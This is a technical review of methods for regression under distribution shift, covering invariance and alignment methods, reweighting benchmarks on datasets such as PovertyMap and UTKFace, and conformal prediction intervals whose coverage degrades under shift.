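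IRM has two further weaknesses in regression. If a network fits every training value exactly, the errors f(x) − y are all zero, so the penalty is zero whatever features the network used. IRM, like reweighting, can then lose its effect. The penalty also misses some constant errors. For example, if the predictions in a country average zero and are all too high by 0.5, multiplying them by a number near 1 does not change the loss to first order, so the derivative is zero.

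### Matching gradients

Fish, from Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, also uses domain labels, but compares the directions in which different domains would change the parameters. If G_i is the gradient of the loss in domain i, the objective is

average loss − γ × average of G_i · G_j over pairs of domains

A positive product means that a small step to reduce the loss in one domain also reduces it in the other. The assumption is that such steps rely on relations that hold in new domains too.

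Optimising this directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Fish approximates them with ordinary training steps:

1. Copy the current parameters θ to θ̃.
2. Take one gradient step on θ̃ for each training domain, in random order.
3. Move the original parameters part of the way to the copy: θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ).

The order of the steps is what makes this work. After a step on the first domain, the gradient for the second has changed slightly. With two domains and a step size α, averaging over both orders gives a total movement of

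−α(G₁ + G₂) + (α²/2) ∇(G₁ · G₂)

plus smaller terms. The first part is ordinary training, and the second increases the agreement between the gradients.

In an artificial classification task, Shi and colleagues gave each domain its own misleading feature along with one stable feature. ERM was 97% accurate in training and 57% accurate in a new domain, while Fish was 93% accurate in both. The direct objective is riskier with squared loss than in classification, because the gradients of squared loss grow with the error. For a single parameter with loss θ² in both domains, the gradients are 2θ and the objective is θ²(1 − 4γ). If γ exceeds 1/4, the objective falls without limit as the errors grow. Fish avoids this when its steps are small, because the agreement term is then much smaller than the ordinary gradient.

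### Aligning the distributions of features

CORAL and domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) seek a different kind of invariance, in which the features have the same distribution in every domain. Both originally compared labelled training data with unlabelled test inputs, but researchers also use them to align several training domains when no test inputs are available.

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, add a penalty on the difference between covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how features vary together:

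λ‖C_train − C_test‖²/(4d²)

Here d is the number of features and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty cannot work alone, because a network could reduce it to zero by giving every input the same features. Sun and Saenko tested the method on object recognition, where leaving the penalty out of training made the distance between the covariances at least 100 times larger.

DANN uses a classifier that tries to tell from the features which domain an input came from. The classifier learns to reduce its own loss, L_d, while the layers that produce the features learn to increase it. Their update is

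θ ← θ − η(∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ)

where L_y is the prediction loss and η is the step size. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) implements the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer, which passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ.

The same kind of classifier can estimate density ratios. If it does no better than guessing, the density ratio of the features is 1 everywhere, so reweighting would have no effect. DANN changes the features to remove the covariate shift instead of correcting for it with weights.

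*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) justifies alignment with an upper bound on a classifier's test error. Apart from terms that shrink with more data, the bound is the sum of three terms: the training error, a measure of how easily the domains can be told apart, and β, the lowest combined error of any single predictor on both domains. Alignment reduces the second term, but it helps only if β stays small, and in regression it often may not.

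### When the target values differ between domains

If the features have the same distribution in two countries, the predictions do too, because the last layer is the same, and so the average prediction is the same in both. For the PovertyMap countries with average wealth of −0.4 and +0.8, perfectly aligning the features would force a mean absolute error of at least 0.6 in one of them, however informative the images were. The network could avoid this only by keeping some information that distinguishes the countries.

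When both countries have known wealth values, the prediction loss counteracts the alignment and training settles on a compromise. An unsurveyed country has no prediction loss to do this. If average wealth is 0 in the training data and 0.8 in the new country, full alignment makes the predictions there average 0, even if the network would otherwise have predicted high wealth.

CORAL's original penalty compares only the covariances of the features, so it allows predicted wealth to differ between countries in average but not in spread. If wealth varies twice as much in one country as in another, a linear last layer on perfectly aligned features still gives predictions with the same spread in both. Some versions also match the feature averages.

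The example with x₁ and x₂ shows the same problem. The variance of x₁ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so aligning feature distributions would exclude it, although it is the only input with a stable relation to y. Arjovsky and colleagues use this case to argue that matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance. IRM allows the distributions of x₁ and y to change as long as the average y for a given representation stays the same.

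Comparing only examples with similar target values would also avoid the problem. Yao and colleagues measured invariance this way, dividing the examples into ten bins by target value and comparing the representations from different domains within each bin. On the crime and StarCraft datasets, C-Mixup's representations differed less between domains than those of the invariance methods they tested. Under pure target shift, matching representations within bins is the right aim. But it requires target values from every domain, so it cannot align representations from a country that has no survey.

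### Ordering features by target value

Rank-N-Contrast (RnC) needs only the target values of the training examples. In *Rank-N-Contrast*, Zha, Cao and colleagues (2022) observed that a network trained to predict temperature from webcam images tended to group its representations by camera. RnC instead trains the network so that distances between representations follow the order of the distances between target values.

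For an example i and another example j, let s_ij be the negative distance between their representations. The loss for the pair is

−log [exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik/τ)]

where τ is a constant and the sum runs over every example k whose target value is at least as far from yᵢ as yⱼ is. Suppose i is a photograph of a 20-year-old and the batch also contains people aged 30, 0 and 70. The 30-year-old should be closer to i than the baby and the 70-year-old, and the baby should be closer than the 70-year-old. If their representations lie at distances of 1, 2 and 5, in that order, the average loss with τ = 1 is 0.12. If the 30-year-old and the baby swap places, it rises to 0.45.

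Zha and colleagues proved that when the loss is close enough to its minimum, the representations have the correct order around every example. They froze the layers that produce these representations and trained a predictor on top. Freezing worked better than continuing to train the whole network. They attribute this to the ordinary regression loss disturbing the order.

The method makes no explicit assumption about the shift. It should help when the features that order the training examples correctly also order the test examples correctly. On webcam images from ten cameras, the representations were arranged by temperature rather than clustered by camera. To get the order right, the network has to place images with the same temperature close together, even if they come from different cameras.

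This pressure disappears if camera and temperature always go together in training, because recognising the camera then also gives the right order. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that RnC cannot tell spurious correlations from real ones. They have better evidence that RnC helps when target values are missing from training. When they removed some age ranges from a training set, the mean absolute error on those ages was 15.9 years with RnC and 18.4 with ordinary training.

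### Conditioning on location

Invariance methods are meant to discard information that distinguishes domains, but sometimes the network needs that information. For example, metal roofs indicate poverty only in some countries, so a model that ignores location must either disregard the roofs or misjudge those countries. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) lets the prediction depend on where the image was taken.

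One network turns the image into features g(x), and another turns its latitude and longitude into a list of numbers ℓ that serves as a continuous description of the domain. During training, an extra layer predicts the domain label from ℓ, and the total loss is

prediction loss + 0.2 × domain-prediction loss

For PovertyMap, the domain label indicates whether a place is urban or rural. The label encourages ℓ to reflect differences between domains, while the coordinates allow ℓ to vary within each domain.

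Of the ways to combine the two networks, feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) had the best score on PovertyMap. It computes

h(a(ℓ) ⊙ g(x) + b(ℓ))

where a, b and h are linear layers and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The location can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse each image feature. If one feature detected metal roofs, its multiplier could be 1 in Kenya and −1 in a country where such roofs indicate poverty. This makes FiLM able to represent some conditional shifts that no single set of weights on the image features could handle.

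The method needs coordinates for every training and test image, but domain labels only for the training images. On PovertyMap, much of the benefit seems to come from the coordinates. With a location network pretrained on photographs from around the world and a simpler way of combining features, the main score was 0.53 without the domain-prediction loss and 0.54 with it.

Coordinates, unlike a country's name, can help in a new country because the training set may include neighbouring countries. With coordinates, the method assumes that the relation between images and wealth changes gradually with location. If it changes abruptly at a border, the method will infer the wrong multipliers from nearby training villages, and unlabelled images from the new country cannot reveal the mistake.

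## Reweighting compared with other methods on the same tasks

Xu and colleagues compared the errors of robust training methods on the four datasets of their Deep Spurious Regression suite, using five random seeds per method. On the three image datasets, they trained a ResNet-18 for 400 passes through the data. For CodeNet, they took a language model pretrained to predict numbers from code, froze its encoder (the part that reads the program) and trained only its decoder for 20 passes.

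The table gives the mean absolute error over the whole test set and, after the slash, the highest error for any single ethnic group, camera, country or programming language.

| Method | UTKFace (years) | SkyFinder (°C) | PovertyMap (index) | CodeNet (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.39 / 9.19 | 3.68 / 5.95 | 0.504 / 0.679 | 268.7 / 350.3 |
| Full inverse weights | 8.42 / 9.62 | 4.25 / 7.13 | 0.522 / 0.750 | 253.7 / 306.3 |
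| Square-root weights | 7.31 / 9.02 | 3.53 / 5.85 | 0.512 / 0.670 | 248.2 / 299.4 |
| LDS (smoothed weights) | 7.23 / 8.90 | 3.85 / 6.44 | 0.501 / 0.712 | 263.1 / 322.4 |
| L-MDS | 7.30 / 8.94 | 3.54 / 5.81 | 0.486 / 0.666 | 243.4 / 299.0 |
| F-MDS | 7.22 / 8.71 | 3.56 / 5.81 | 0.488 / 0.670 | 250.5 / 287.2 |
| Group DRO | 7.43 / 9.02 | 3.62 / 6.00 | 0.492 / 0.648 | – |
| DANN | 7.97 / 9.69 | 4.04 / 6.75 | 0.689 / 0.869 | 276.0 / 348.8 |
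| RnC | 7.38 / 9.22 | 3.49 / 5.69 | 0.494 / 0.675 | – |

Full inverse weights raised the overall error by 14% on UTKFace, 15% on SkyFinder and 4% on PovertyMap. They also raised the error in the worst group on all three. On CodeNet they lowered the overall error by 6% and the error for the worst language by 13%.

The weights clearly changed the errors on images, so the failures there do not come from an exact fit to the training data cancelling the weights. A small effective sample size is one possible reason. CodeNet may also suit the weights better, because its shift is close to the target shift for which inverse-frequency weights are correct. But the UTKFace test set is also meant to be spread evenly over target values, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

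Square-root weights were safer, with lower error than ERM on every dataset except PovertyMap. L-MDS, which also accounts for the spurious attribute, had lower error than ERM on all four datasets. It matched square-root weights on UTKFace and SkyFinder, and was 2% better on CodeNet and 5% better on PovertyMap, where the countries differ greatly in both wealth and number of images.

RnC and DANN do not weight examples. RnC had the lowest error of any method on SkyFinder and was close to ERM on UTKFace. DANN did worse than ERM on every dataset. Its error was 37% higher on PovertyMap, 8–10% higher on the other image datasets and 3% higher on CodeNet, where all the languages share one distribution of running times. This pattern is consistent with feature alignment doing the most harm where target values differ most between domains. However, Xu and colleagues list only one strength for DANN's alignment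 term, and a weaker setting might have done less damage.

### Dense and sparse regions

Weighting had opposite effects in different parts of the data. The next table shows how error changed relative to ERM for many-shot pairs of target range and attribute (over 100 training examples) and few-shot pairs (fewer than 20).

| Dataset | Full inverse, many | Full inverse, few | Square-root, many | Square-root, few | L-MDS, many | L-MDS, few |
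|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | +43% | +6% | +3% | −4% | +7% | −6% |
| SkyFinder | +78% | +1% | +3% | −7% | +5% | −7% |
| PovertyMap | +89% | −6% | +46% | −3% | +6% | −5% |
| CodeNet | +8% | −13% | +8% | −16% | −1% | −17% |

Weighting increased the error in the dense region in 11 of the 12 cases and reduced the error in the sparse region in 10. On the image datasets UTKFace and SkyFinder, full inverse weights greatly increased the dense-region error without reducing the sparse-region error.

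The figures for PovertyMap's dense region are unstable. Changing only the shape of F-MDS's smoothing kernel raised its many-shot error from 0.278 to 0.434. Methods other than reweighting can also raise error in the dense region while lowering it in the sparse region. On SkyFinder, RnC's error was 7% higher than ERM's in the dense region and 8% lower in the sparse region.

The benefit of weighting also depended on the amount of data. F-MDS lowered the overall error by 0.17 years with the full UTKFace training set, 0.11 years with half of the photographs, 0.21 years with a fifth, and 1.37 years with a tenth (from 14.02 to 12.65). Nearly all of the last gain came from combinations with few or no training examples. For combinations that still had 20 to 100 examples, the error rose from 8.3 to 9.0 years.

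### How firm the gains are

Several of these differences are close to the variation between seeds. On UTKFace, most methods have a standard deviation of about 0.1 years, so the 0.08-year difference between square-root weights and ERM is weak evidence that one is better. On SkyFinder, the standard deviations are printed as 0.0, meaning below 0.05, and the improvement of 0.15 from square-root weights is much larger. On CodeNet, the standard deviations are below 3 ms, while full inverse weights, square-root weights and L-MDS give gains of 15 to 25 ms.

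The printed deviations for PovertyMap are also 0.0, but this rounding is too coarse to judge the 0.018 improvement from L-MDS, since a deviation of 0.04 would print as 0.0. The deviations measure variation between seeds, so they also leave out the uncertainty from having only 545 test images.

Choosing the best settings could also explain something like half of F-MDS's apparent gain over ERM on UTKFace. Xu and colleagues tried 12 versions of F-MDS, and their main result of 7.22 matches the best of them. Seven of the 12 did no better than ERM's 7.39, and the average of all 12 was 7.38. The standard deviation between seeds is 0.1, so an average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.045. If all 12 settings were equally good, the best would typically come out about 0.07 below their average by luck alone, compared with an apparent gain of 0.17.

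The evidence from the other image datasets is stronger. Every version of L-MDS and F-MDS in the same search had a lower overall error than ERM on both SkyFinder and PovertyMap. Reporting only the best version can't explain this, although all the comparisons rely on the same ERM runs. The worst-country score is less dependable because it is sensitive to the choice of smoothing kernel. L-MDS improved it by 0.013 over ERM with a Gaussian kernel, and by a further 0.042 with a Laplacian one.

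Each table of results in the paper ends with a row of gains over ERM. This row makes the new methods look stronger than they are because it takes the best of three variants (L-MDS, F-MDS and the two combined) separately for each column. For CodeNet, it lists gains of 1.7 ms in the many-shot region and 116.3 ms in the few-shot region, but no single model achieved both. The first gain came from L-MDS and the second from the combination, whose many-shot error was 40 ms higher than ERM's.

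The published ranking of methods across all datasets puts L-MDS first with an average rank of 3.55, F-MDS second with 3.68 and RnC third with 4.70, but it omits square-root weights. The paper's appendix gives their ranks as 3.42 on UTKFace, 4.17 on SkyFinder, 7.33 on PovertyMap and 3.61 on CodeNet, which average 4.63 and would put them third. RnC has no CodeNet result, so this comparison isn't quite fair. On the three image datasets alone, RnC averages 4.70 and square-root weights 4.97. Either way, square-root weighting ranks close to the best competing method, though it is a one-line change to the loss and needs no attribute labels.

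### Earlier comparisons on PovertyMap and other datasets

Older results on PovertyMap gave little reason to expect robust training to help much. For the original task with unseen countries, Crasto and Rolf list worst-group correlations, averaged over the five folds, of 0.45 for ERM, 0.41 for both IRM and Group DRO, and 0.39 for CORAL. The standard errors are 0.03 to 0.05, so all four methods may be equally good, but there is no sign that IRM, Group DRO or CORAL beats ERM.

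Yao and colleagues compared C-Mixup with these methods and others on five regression tasks. The scores below are for the worst domain, except on RCF-MNIST, where they cover the whole test set. Errors are root mean squared errors.

| Method | RCF-MNIST, error | PovertyMap, correlation | Crime, error | SkillCraft, error | Drug-target, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.162 | 0.50 | 0.173 | 10.18 | 0.429 |
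| Group DRO | 0.232 | 0.39 | 0.168 | 8.13 | 0.407 |
| IRM | 0.153 | 0.43 | 0.155 | 7.85 | 0.432 |
| CORAL | 0.163 | 0.44 | 0.166 | 8.27 | 0.432 |
| Fish | 0.263 | 0.30 | 0.152 | 8.68 | 0.443 |
| Mixup | 0.176 | 0.46 | 0.154 | 9.21 | 0.437 |
| C-Mixup | 0.146 | 0.53 | 0.146 | 7.36 | 0.458 |

Group DRO, the only reweighting method in the comparison, did better than ERM on Crime and SkillCraft and worse on the other three tasks. Fish ranked second on Crime and last on PovertyMap and RCF-MNIST. C-Mixup was the only method that improved on ERM on all five tasks.

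On PovertyMap, part of C-Mixup's 0.03 lead over ERM may come from a difference in networks. Yao and colleagues copied most of the competing scores from the WILDS benchmark, for which Koh and colleagues used ResNet-18, but they name the larger ResNet-50 as the network for this dataset. A more controlled test added C-Mixup's way of choosing pairs to three other techniques for mixing images. Worst-group correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.53 with CutMix, from 0.47 to 0.50 with PuzzleMix and from 0.49 to 0.53 with AutoMix. These gains are better evidence for C-Mixup than its lead over copied scores, since only the choice of pairs changed. They do not show a large advantage over ERM, because all three techniques scored below ERM's 0.50 without C-Mixup.

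*Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression* (2025) extended the comparison to newer ways of creating examples. Its method, CEMS, fits a curved surface to neighbouring training examples and draws new examples from it. CEMS had the lowest error in the worst SkillCraft league, at 6.32, followed by ADA at 6.88. But on PovertyMap, where higher scores are better, C-Mixup still led with 0.53, followed by ADA with 0.52, while CEMS and ERM both scored 0.50. On RCF-MNIST, ADA's error of 0.175 was higher than ERM's 0.164.

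Crasto and Rolf achieved a larger improvement on PovertyMap in 2025 by combining images and coordinates through FiLM. Their worst-group correlation was 0.57, with a standard error of 0.03, compared with the best earlier score of 0.53 on the WILDS leaderboard. With three other ways of encoding the coordinates, FiLM scored 0.52, 0.55 and 0.56, so most of its advantage over ERM's 0.45 does not depend on one particular encoding, although its lead over 0.53 is less secure.

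FiLM's score depended on the coordinates. When Crasto and Rolf gave it only the urban or rural label, it scored 0.43. When they restored the coordinates and removed the extra loss for predicting that label, it scored 0.57 again. The result therefore shows the value of additional information about each image, but not that FiLM would beat reweighting if both had the same information. One could in principle train the same network with a weighted loss.

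### What can reverse a ranking

ERM's score also depends on how well its settings are chosen, and the SkillCraft results show how much this can matter. Yao and colleagues measured an error of 10.18 for ERM in the worst league, the highest of any method in their table. *Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression* reports 7.91 for ERM but the same scores for C-Mixup. The gap between the two ERM figures is larger than the gaps between most of the robust methods. With the lower figure, ERM would beat Group DRO, CORAL, Fish and mixup, and C-Mixup's advantage over it would shrink from 28% to 7%.

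Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tried to remove this source of error for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video, sound and text. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods, none of which reweights examples. On every dataset, they tried each method with its default settings and 10 random alternatives. They used validation data from the training domains to pick the best setting, then repeated it with two more seeds, training 7,402 networks in all. They cite DomainBed, an earlier benchmark for models with a single kind of input, for the finding that carefully tuned ERM can match or outperform many specialised methods.

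Most of their tasks are classification, but one is to predict the strength of sentiment in video clips as a number. On average over two shifts between datasets, ERM had a mean absolute error of 1.42 and the specialised methods ranged from 1.36 to 1.51. One that reverses gradients, as DANN does, had the same error as ERM. The best specialised method lowered ERM's error by 4%, while training on the test domain itself lowered it by a third, to 0.95. Tuned ERM did not match the specialised methods on every task. In classifying motor faults, the best of them was right 78% of the time and ERM 70%.

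The source of the validation data can also determine which method performs best. PovertyMap's validation set comes from countries outside the training set, and Crasto and Rolf used it to choose when to stop training. Xu and colleagues balanced their UTKFace validation set across ages and ethnic groups as evenly as the test set. A team without such data would have to tune on examples that resemble the training set, and might reject a useful method.

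Suppose 90% of the validation photographs came from UTKFace's many-shot region and 10% from its few-shot region. Given the errors in those regions, ERM's average error would be 4.6 years and L-MDS's 4.9, so the team would choose ERM. If the two regions were equally common, L-MDS would be slightly ahead. L-MDS overtakes ERM when the many-shot region's share falls below about 56%. The right choice therefore depends on how common each region will be when the model is in use, which can't be determined from the training data.

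Some methods have the further advantage of group labels. L-MDS, F-MDS, Group DRO and DANN require the ethnic group or camera of each training image, while LDS, square-root weights and RnC do not. On UTKFace, these labels made almost no difference to the overall error, which was 7.23 for LDS and 7.22 for F-MDS. They may have helped more for the ethnic group with the highest error, where LDS had 8.90 (deviation 0.1) and F-MDS 8.71 (deviation 0.2).

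The same predictions can rank differently under different metrics. Averaged over CodeNet's languages, full inverse weights had a lower mean absolute error than LDS (253.5 against 263.3 ms). LDS had a lower geometric mean error, which is the nth root of the product of n errors (126.4 against 132.5).

For a given mean absolute error, a lower geometric mean indicates less uniform errors. Errors of 1 and 9 have the same average as two errors of 5, but their geometric mean is 3 rather than 5. A method can therefore lower its geometric mean by making many predictions almost perfect and leaving a few very bad. Xu and colleagues interpret their methods' low geometric means as a sign of more uniform accuracy, which these results do not support.

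Dong and colleagues found a smaller reversal in the sentiment task. The method that most accurately classified clips as positive or negative (66.6%, against 65.6% for ERM) had a slightly higher mean absolute error than ERM.

### Larger studies of classification

Comparisons large enough to tell real differences between methods from chance exist mainly for classification. In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 classification datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random settings for each method on each dataset, repeated the best setting with three seeds, and trained over 10,000 models in total.

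Without any group labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9%. Weighting each class by its inverse frequency raised this to 63.6%, square-root weights to 64.2% and Group DRO, with classes as groups, to 64.5%. Training on CVaR lowered it to 57.8%. Reweighting thus looks better here than in the regression suite, but 2.7 of the 3.7 points gained with inverse weights come from one collection of chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 73.7%.

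The gains also depended on the type of shift. Yang and colleagues found consistent gains where classes were unbalanced or correlated with a misleading attribute. They found little gain where only the attributes were unbalanced, and none where the test set contained attributes absent from training, the case most like a new country. These results may differ from those for regression partly because a classifier can become more accurate on a rare class just by moving its decision threshold, while a regression model has to predict the right number.

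These experiments also show that a poor rule for deciding when to stop training can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared stopping rules that don't use group labels on six of the datasets. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points below the best available, on average. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lost only 1.8 points. A regression model has no classes, so the nearest equivalent would be to stop when the error in the worst range of target values is lowest. That rule would need enough validation examples in each range, which may be difficult to get, since some combinations in UTKFace have only one test photograph.

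Yang and colleagues balanced the data separately for the final classifier and for the layers that produce the representation. Balancing it only for the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under misleading attributes and 11.9 under unbalanced classes. Balancing it only for the representation layers lowered accuracy by 0.3 and 0.2 points, respectively. This suggests that reweighting can help a network combine features but does little to help it learn them.

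This might also help explain the regression results. Full inverse weights reduced the error only on CodeNet, where Xu and colleagues had frozen the encoder, so the weights could not change its features. On the image datasets, the weights affected the whole network. Training the image networks by ERM and then refitting only the last layer with weights would show whether this difference matters.

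## Prediction intervals under distribution shift

Distribution shift can also make a model's stated uncertainty wrong. A prediction interval gives a lower and an upper limit for the true value. Coverage is the share of test cases in which the interval contains the true value, and it should be 90% for 90% intervals. If a wealth model gives 90% intervals for 1,000 villages and only 700 contain the surveyed wealth, its coverage is 70% and the model is overconfident. Coverage means little without interval length, because an infinitely long interval always contains the true value.

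### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction can add intervals to any trained model. It needs a calibration set of n labelled examples kept out of training. For 90% intervals, it works as follows.

1. Compute the model's absolute error on each calibration example.
2. Let q be the kth smallest of these errors, where k is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new input x, give the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

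Suppose the errors on nine calibration villages are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Then k is 9 and q is 0.9, so a village with a predicted wealth of 0.3 gets the interval from −0.6 to 1.2. If the new village comes from the same distribution as the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The new error is the largest one time in ten, so the interval contains the true wealth at least nine times in ten. With fewer than nine calibration examples, k would exceed n and the method could not give a finite 90% interval.

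This argument requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. It does not require an accurate model or normally distributed errors. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a shift between calibration and test data breaks exchangeability. If the errors are normally distributed and their typical size doubles in a new country, intervals of the old length cover 59% of cases instead of 90%. If the errors keep their spread but predictions become too high by one standard deviation on average, coverage falls to 74%.

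Exchangeability can also fail because of how the calibration set is chosen. Lawal and colleagues predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines from repeated sensor readings. Their 95% intervals covered 90% of readings from other engines when they calibrated on engines that also appeared in training, and 96% when they kept whole engines out of training for calibration. Wealth maps could have the same problem if the calibration villages are neighbours of the training villages.

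Even under exchangeability, the guarantee applies only to coverage averaged over all inputs. For example, intervals with 98% coverage in towns and 82% in rural areas meet a 90% guarantee if the two are equally common. Intervals of constant length make such differences more likely. Conformalised quantile regression lets the length vary by training a model to predict a lower and an upper limit for each input. The calibration step then moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount, so that the required share of calibration values falls between them.

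### Coverage on eight image datasets

The benchmark in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* has eight datasets of 64 by 64 pixel images, with 6,592 to 20,614 training images each. Two of the datasets are synthetic.

| Dataset | Value to predict | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | number of cells in a microscope image | 51–150 cells | 1–200 cells |
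| ChairAngle-Gap | angle of a chair | 0–30° and 60–90° | 0–90° |
| AssetWealth | wealth index | some African countries | other African countries |
| VentricularVolume | volume of the heart's left ventricle | end of contraction | just before contraction |
| BrainTumourPixels | tumour area in a brain scan | random 80% of scans | other scans |
| SkinLesionPixels | area of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia |
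| HistologyNucleiPixels | area of cell nuclei in tissue | two collections | a third collection |
| AerialBuildingPixels | area covered by buildings | Austin and Chicago | West Tyrol, Austria |

Gustafsson and colleagues added four variants of the synthetic tasks. Cells and ChairAngle have no shift, Cells-Gap leaves the middle of the range out of training, and ChairAngle-Tails leaves out both ends.

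They tested ten methods, all based on the image network ResNet-34. Five of them give an interval for every image. Conformal prediction uses the constant-length intervals described above. An ensemble trains five networks and bases the interval on how much their predictions differ. The Gaussian method trains one network to predict both a mean and a variance, and the Gaussian ensemble combines five such networks. Quantile regression predicts the interval's two limits directly. The other five methods add a rule for withholding some predictions.

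Before testing, the researchers adjusted every method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of a validation set from the training distribution. These are the average percentages of test values covered:

| Dataset | Conformal | Ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells (no shift) | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cells-Tails | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
| Cells-Gap | 64 | 68 | 66 | 71 | 64 |
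| ChairAngle (no shift) | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 66 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| AssetWealth | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| VentricularVolume | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
| BrainTumourPixels | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| SkinLesionPixels | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

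Without a shift, every method's intervals have coverage within about one percentage point of the 90% target. Under a shift, every method falls short, though only slightly for wealth and brain tumours. The synthetic results are worse than they look. In Cells-Tails, about half of the test images have cell counts within the training range. If the intervals covered 90% of those, they covered only 10–27% of the rest.

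Coverage tended to be lower where the mean absolute error rose more between validation and test data. The tissue images were an exception, and they also reversed the usual ranking of methods. On the validation images, the Gaussian ensemble's intervals were longer on average than the conformal ones, yet its test coverage was 55%, compared with 84% for the conformal method. The ensemble probably gave short intervals to many test images with large errors, which the conformal method cannot do because its intervals all have the same length.

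### Withholding predictions

In selective prediction, the model gives a prediction only if an uncertainty score is below a threshold. Gustafsson and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of validation images passed. For the score that worked best, they fitted a mixture of four Gaussian distributions to the network's representations of the training images and treated images in low-density regions as uncertain. Other scores used the distance to the ten nearest training representations, or the predicted variance.

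The next table shows what the mixture score did for the Gaussian method.

| Dataset | Coverage, all images | Coverage, images with a prediction | Share with a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54% | 89% | 54% |
| Cells-Gap | 66% | 89% | 49% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62% | 90% | 66% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69% | 91% | 65% |
| AssetWealth | 84% | 85% | 94% |
| VentricularVolume | 73% | 75% | 71% |
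| BrainTumourPixels | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| SkinLesionPixels | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 59% | 60% | 91% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 70% | 77% | 65% |

On the synthetic datasets, the score rejected almost exactly the images whose values were missing from training, but on the real datasets it often rejected the wrong images. Based on the reported figures, the intervals would have covered about 14% of the rejected images in Cells-Tails but 68% of those in VentricularVolume, not far below the 75% for the images it kept. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the difference but suggest that real images may need better density models.

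Instead of withholding a prediction, a model can widen its interval. *Density-Regression* (Bui and Liu, 2024) divides the predicted variance by the density of the representation, so halving the density doubles the variance. Bui and Liu report uncertainty estimates competitive with those of slower methods on weather and depth data. But this method also relies on low density indicating large errors, which it hardly did for the heart images.

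### Later tests

The 2023 scores describe one network architecture on small images. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) used one of the same datasets, VentricularVolume, but calibrated on 5 to 50 labelled examples from the shifted data. Calibration and test examples are then exchangeable, so the coverage guarantee holds even though the model was trained on a different distribution. The shift makes the intervals longer.

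Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' method shortens prediction intervals by correcting the model's average error. If a model underestimates three people's ages by 18, 20 and 22 years, a symmetric interval centred on its prediction must extend at least 22 years in both directions to cover all three. Adding 20 years to each prediction first leaves errors of at most 2 years. With few labels, the estimate of the average error is uncertain, so the method applies the full correction only when the estimate is clearly different from zero. They trained an age model on people aged 18 to 50 and tested it on older people. With 50 calibration examples, their intervals were about a third as long as standard conformal ones.

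Prediction intervals also lose coverage on other kinds of data. In 2026, Lawal and colleagues tested twelve methods on seven engineering datasets with 95% intervals. Under the hardest shifts, the eleven methods that always gave an interval averaged 40–75% coverage. Coverage averaged 46% where the test inputs lay outside the training range and 81% where the main change was in the relation between x and y.

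The methods failed in different ways. Tree-based models predict a constant beyond the training range, so on a building-energy task their intervals stayed in place while the true values rose, and coverage was 2–4%. Gaussian processes, which measure similarity between inputs, gave wider intervals far from the training data. On a ship dataset, one version covered every test value, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of values in the data. Ensembles usually gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, but not wide enough, and their coverage averaged 60%. Choosing settings on data from the training distribution did not consistently improve results under these shifts.

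### Weighting the calibration errors

An unsurveyed country has no labelled villages for calibration. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs only unlabelled inputs from it. The method gives each calibration example its density ratio w(xᵢ) as a weight. For a new input x, q is the smallest calibration error for which

Σ w(xᵢ) over examples with errors up to q ≥ 0.9 [Σ w(xᵢ) over all examples + w(x)]

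With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. If the shift is a pure covariate shift and the ratio is known, coverage is at least 90% on average.

In the earlier example, 90 of 100 examples have x = 1 and a ratio of 1/9, and ten have x = 2 and a ratio of 9. Suppose these are calibration examples, and that errors at x = 2 are always larger than at x = 1. Without weights, k is 91, so q is the smallest of the ten errors at x = 2. A new error there is that small only one time in eleven. Since 90% of test inputs have x = 2, overall coverage is about 18%. With weights, the total weight for a new input at x = 2 is 109, and the weights of the examples with errors up to q must add up to at least 98.1. The weights of all the examples except the one with the largest error add up to only 91, so q is the largest error, and coverage at x = 2 is ten in eleven.

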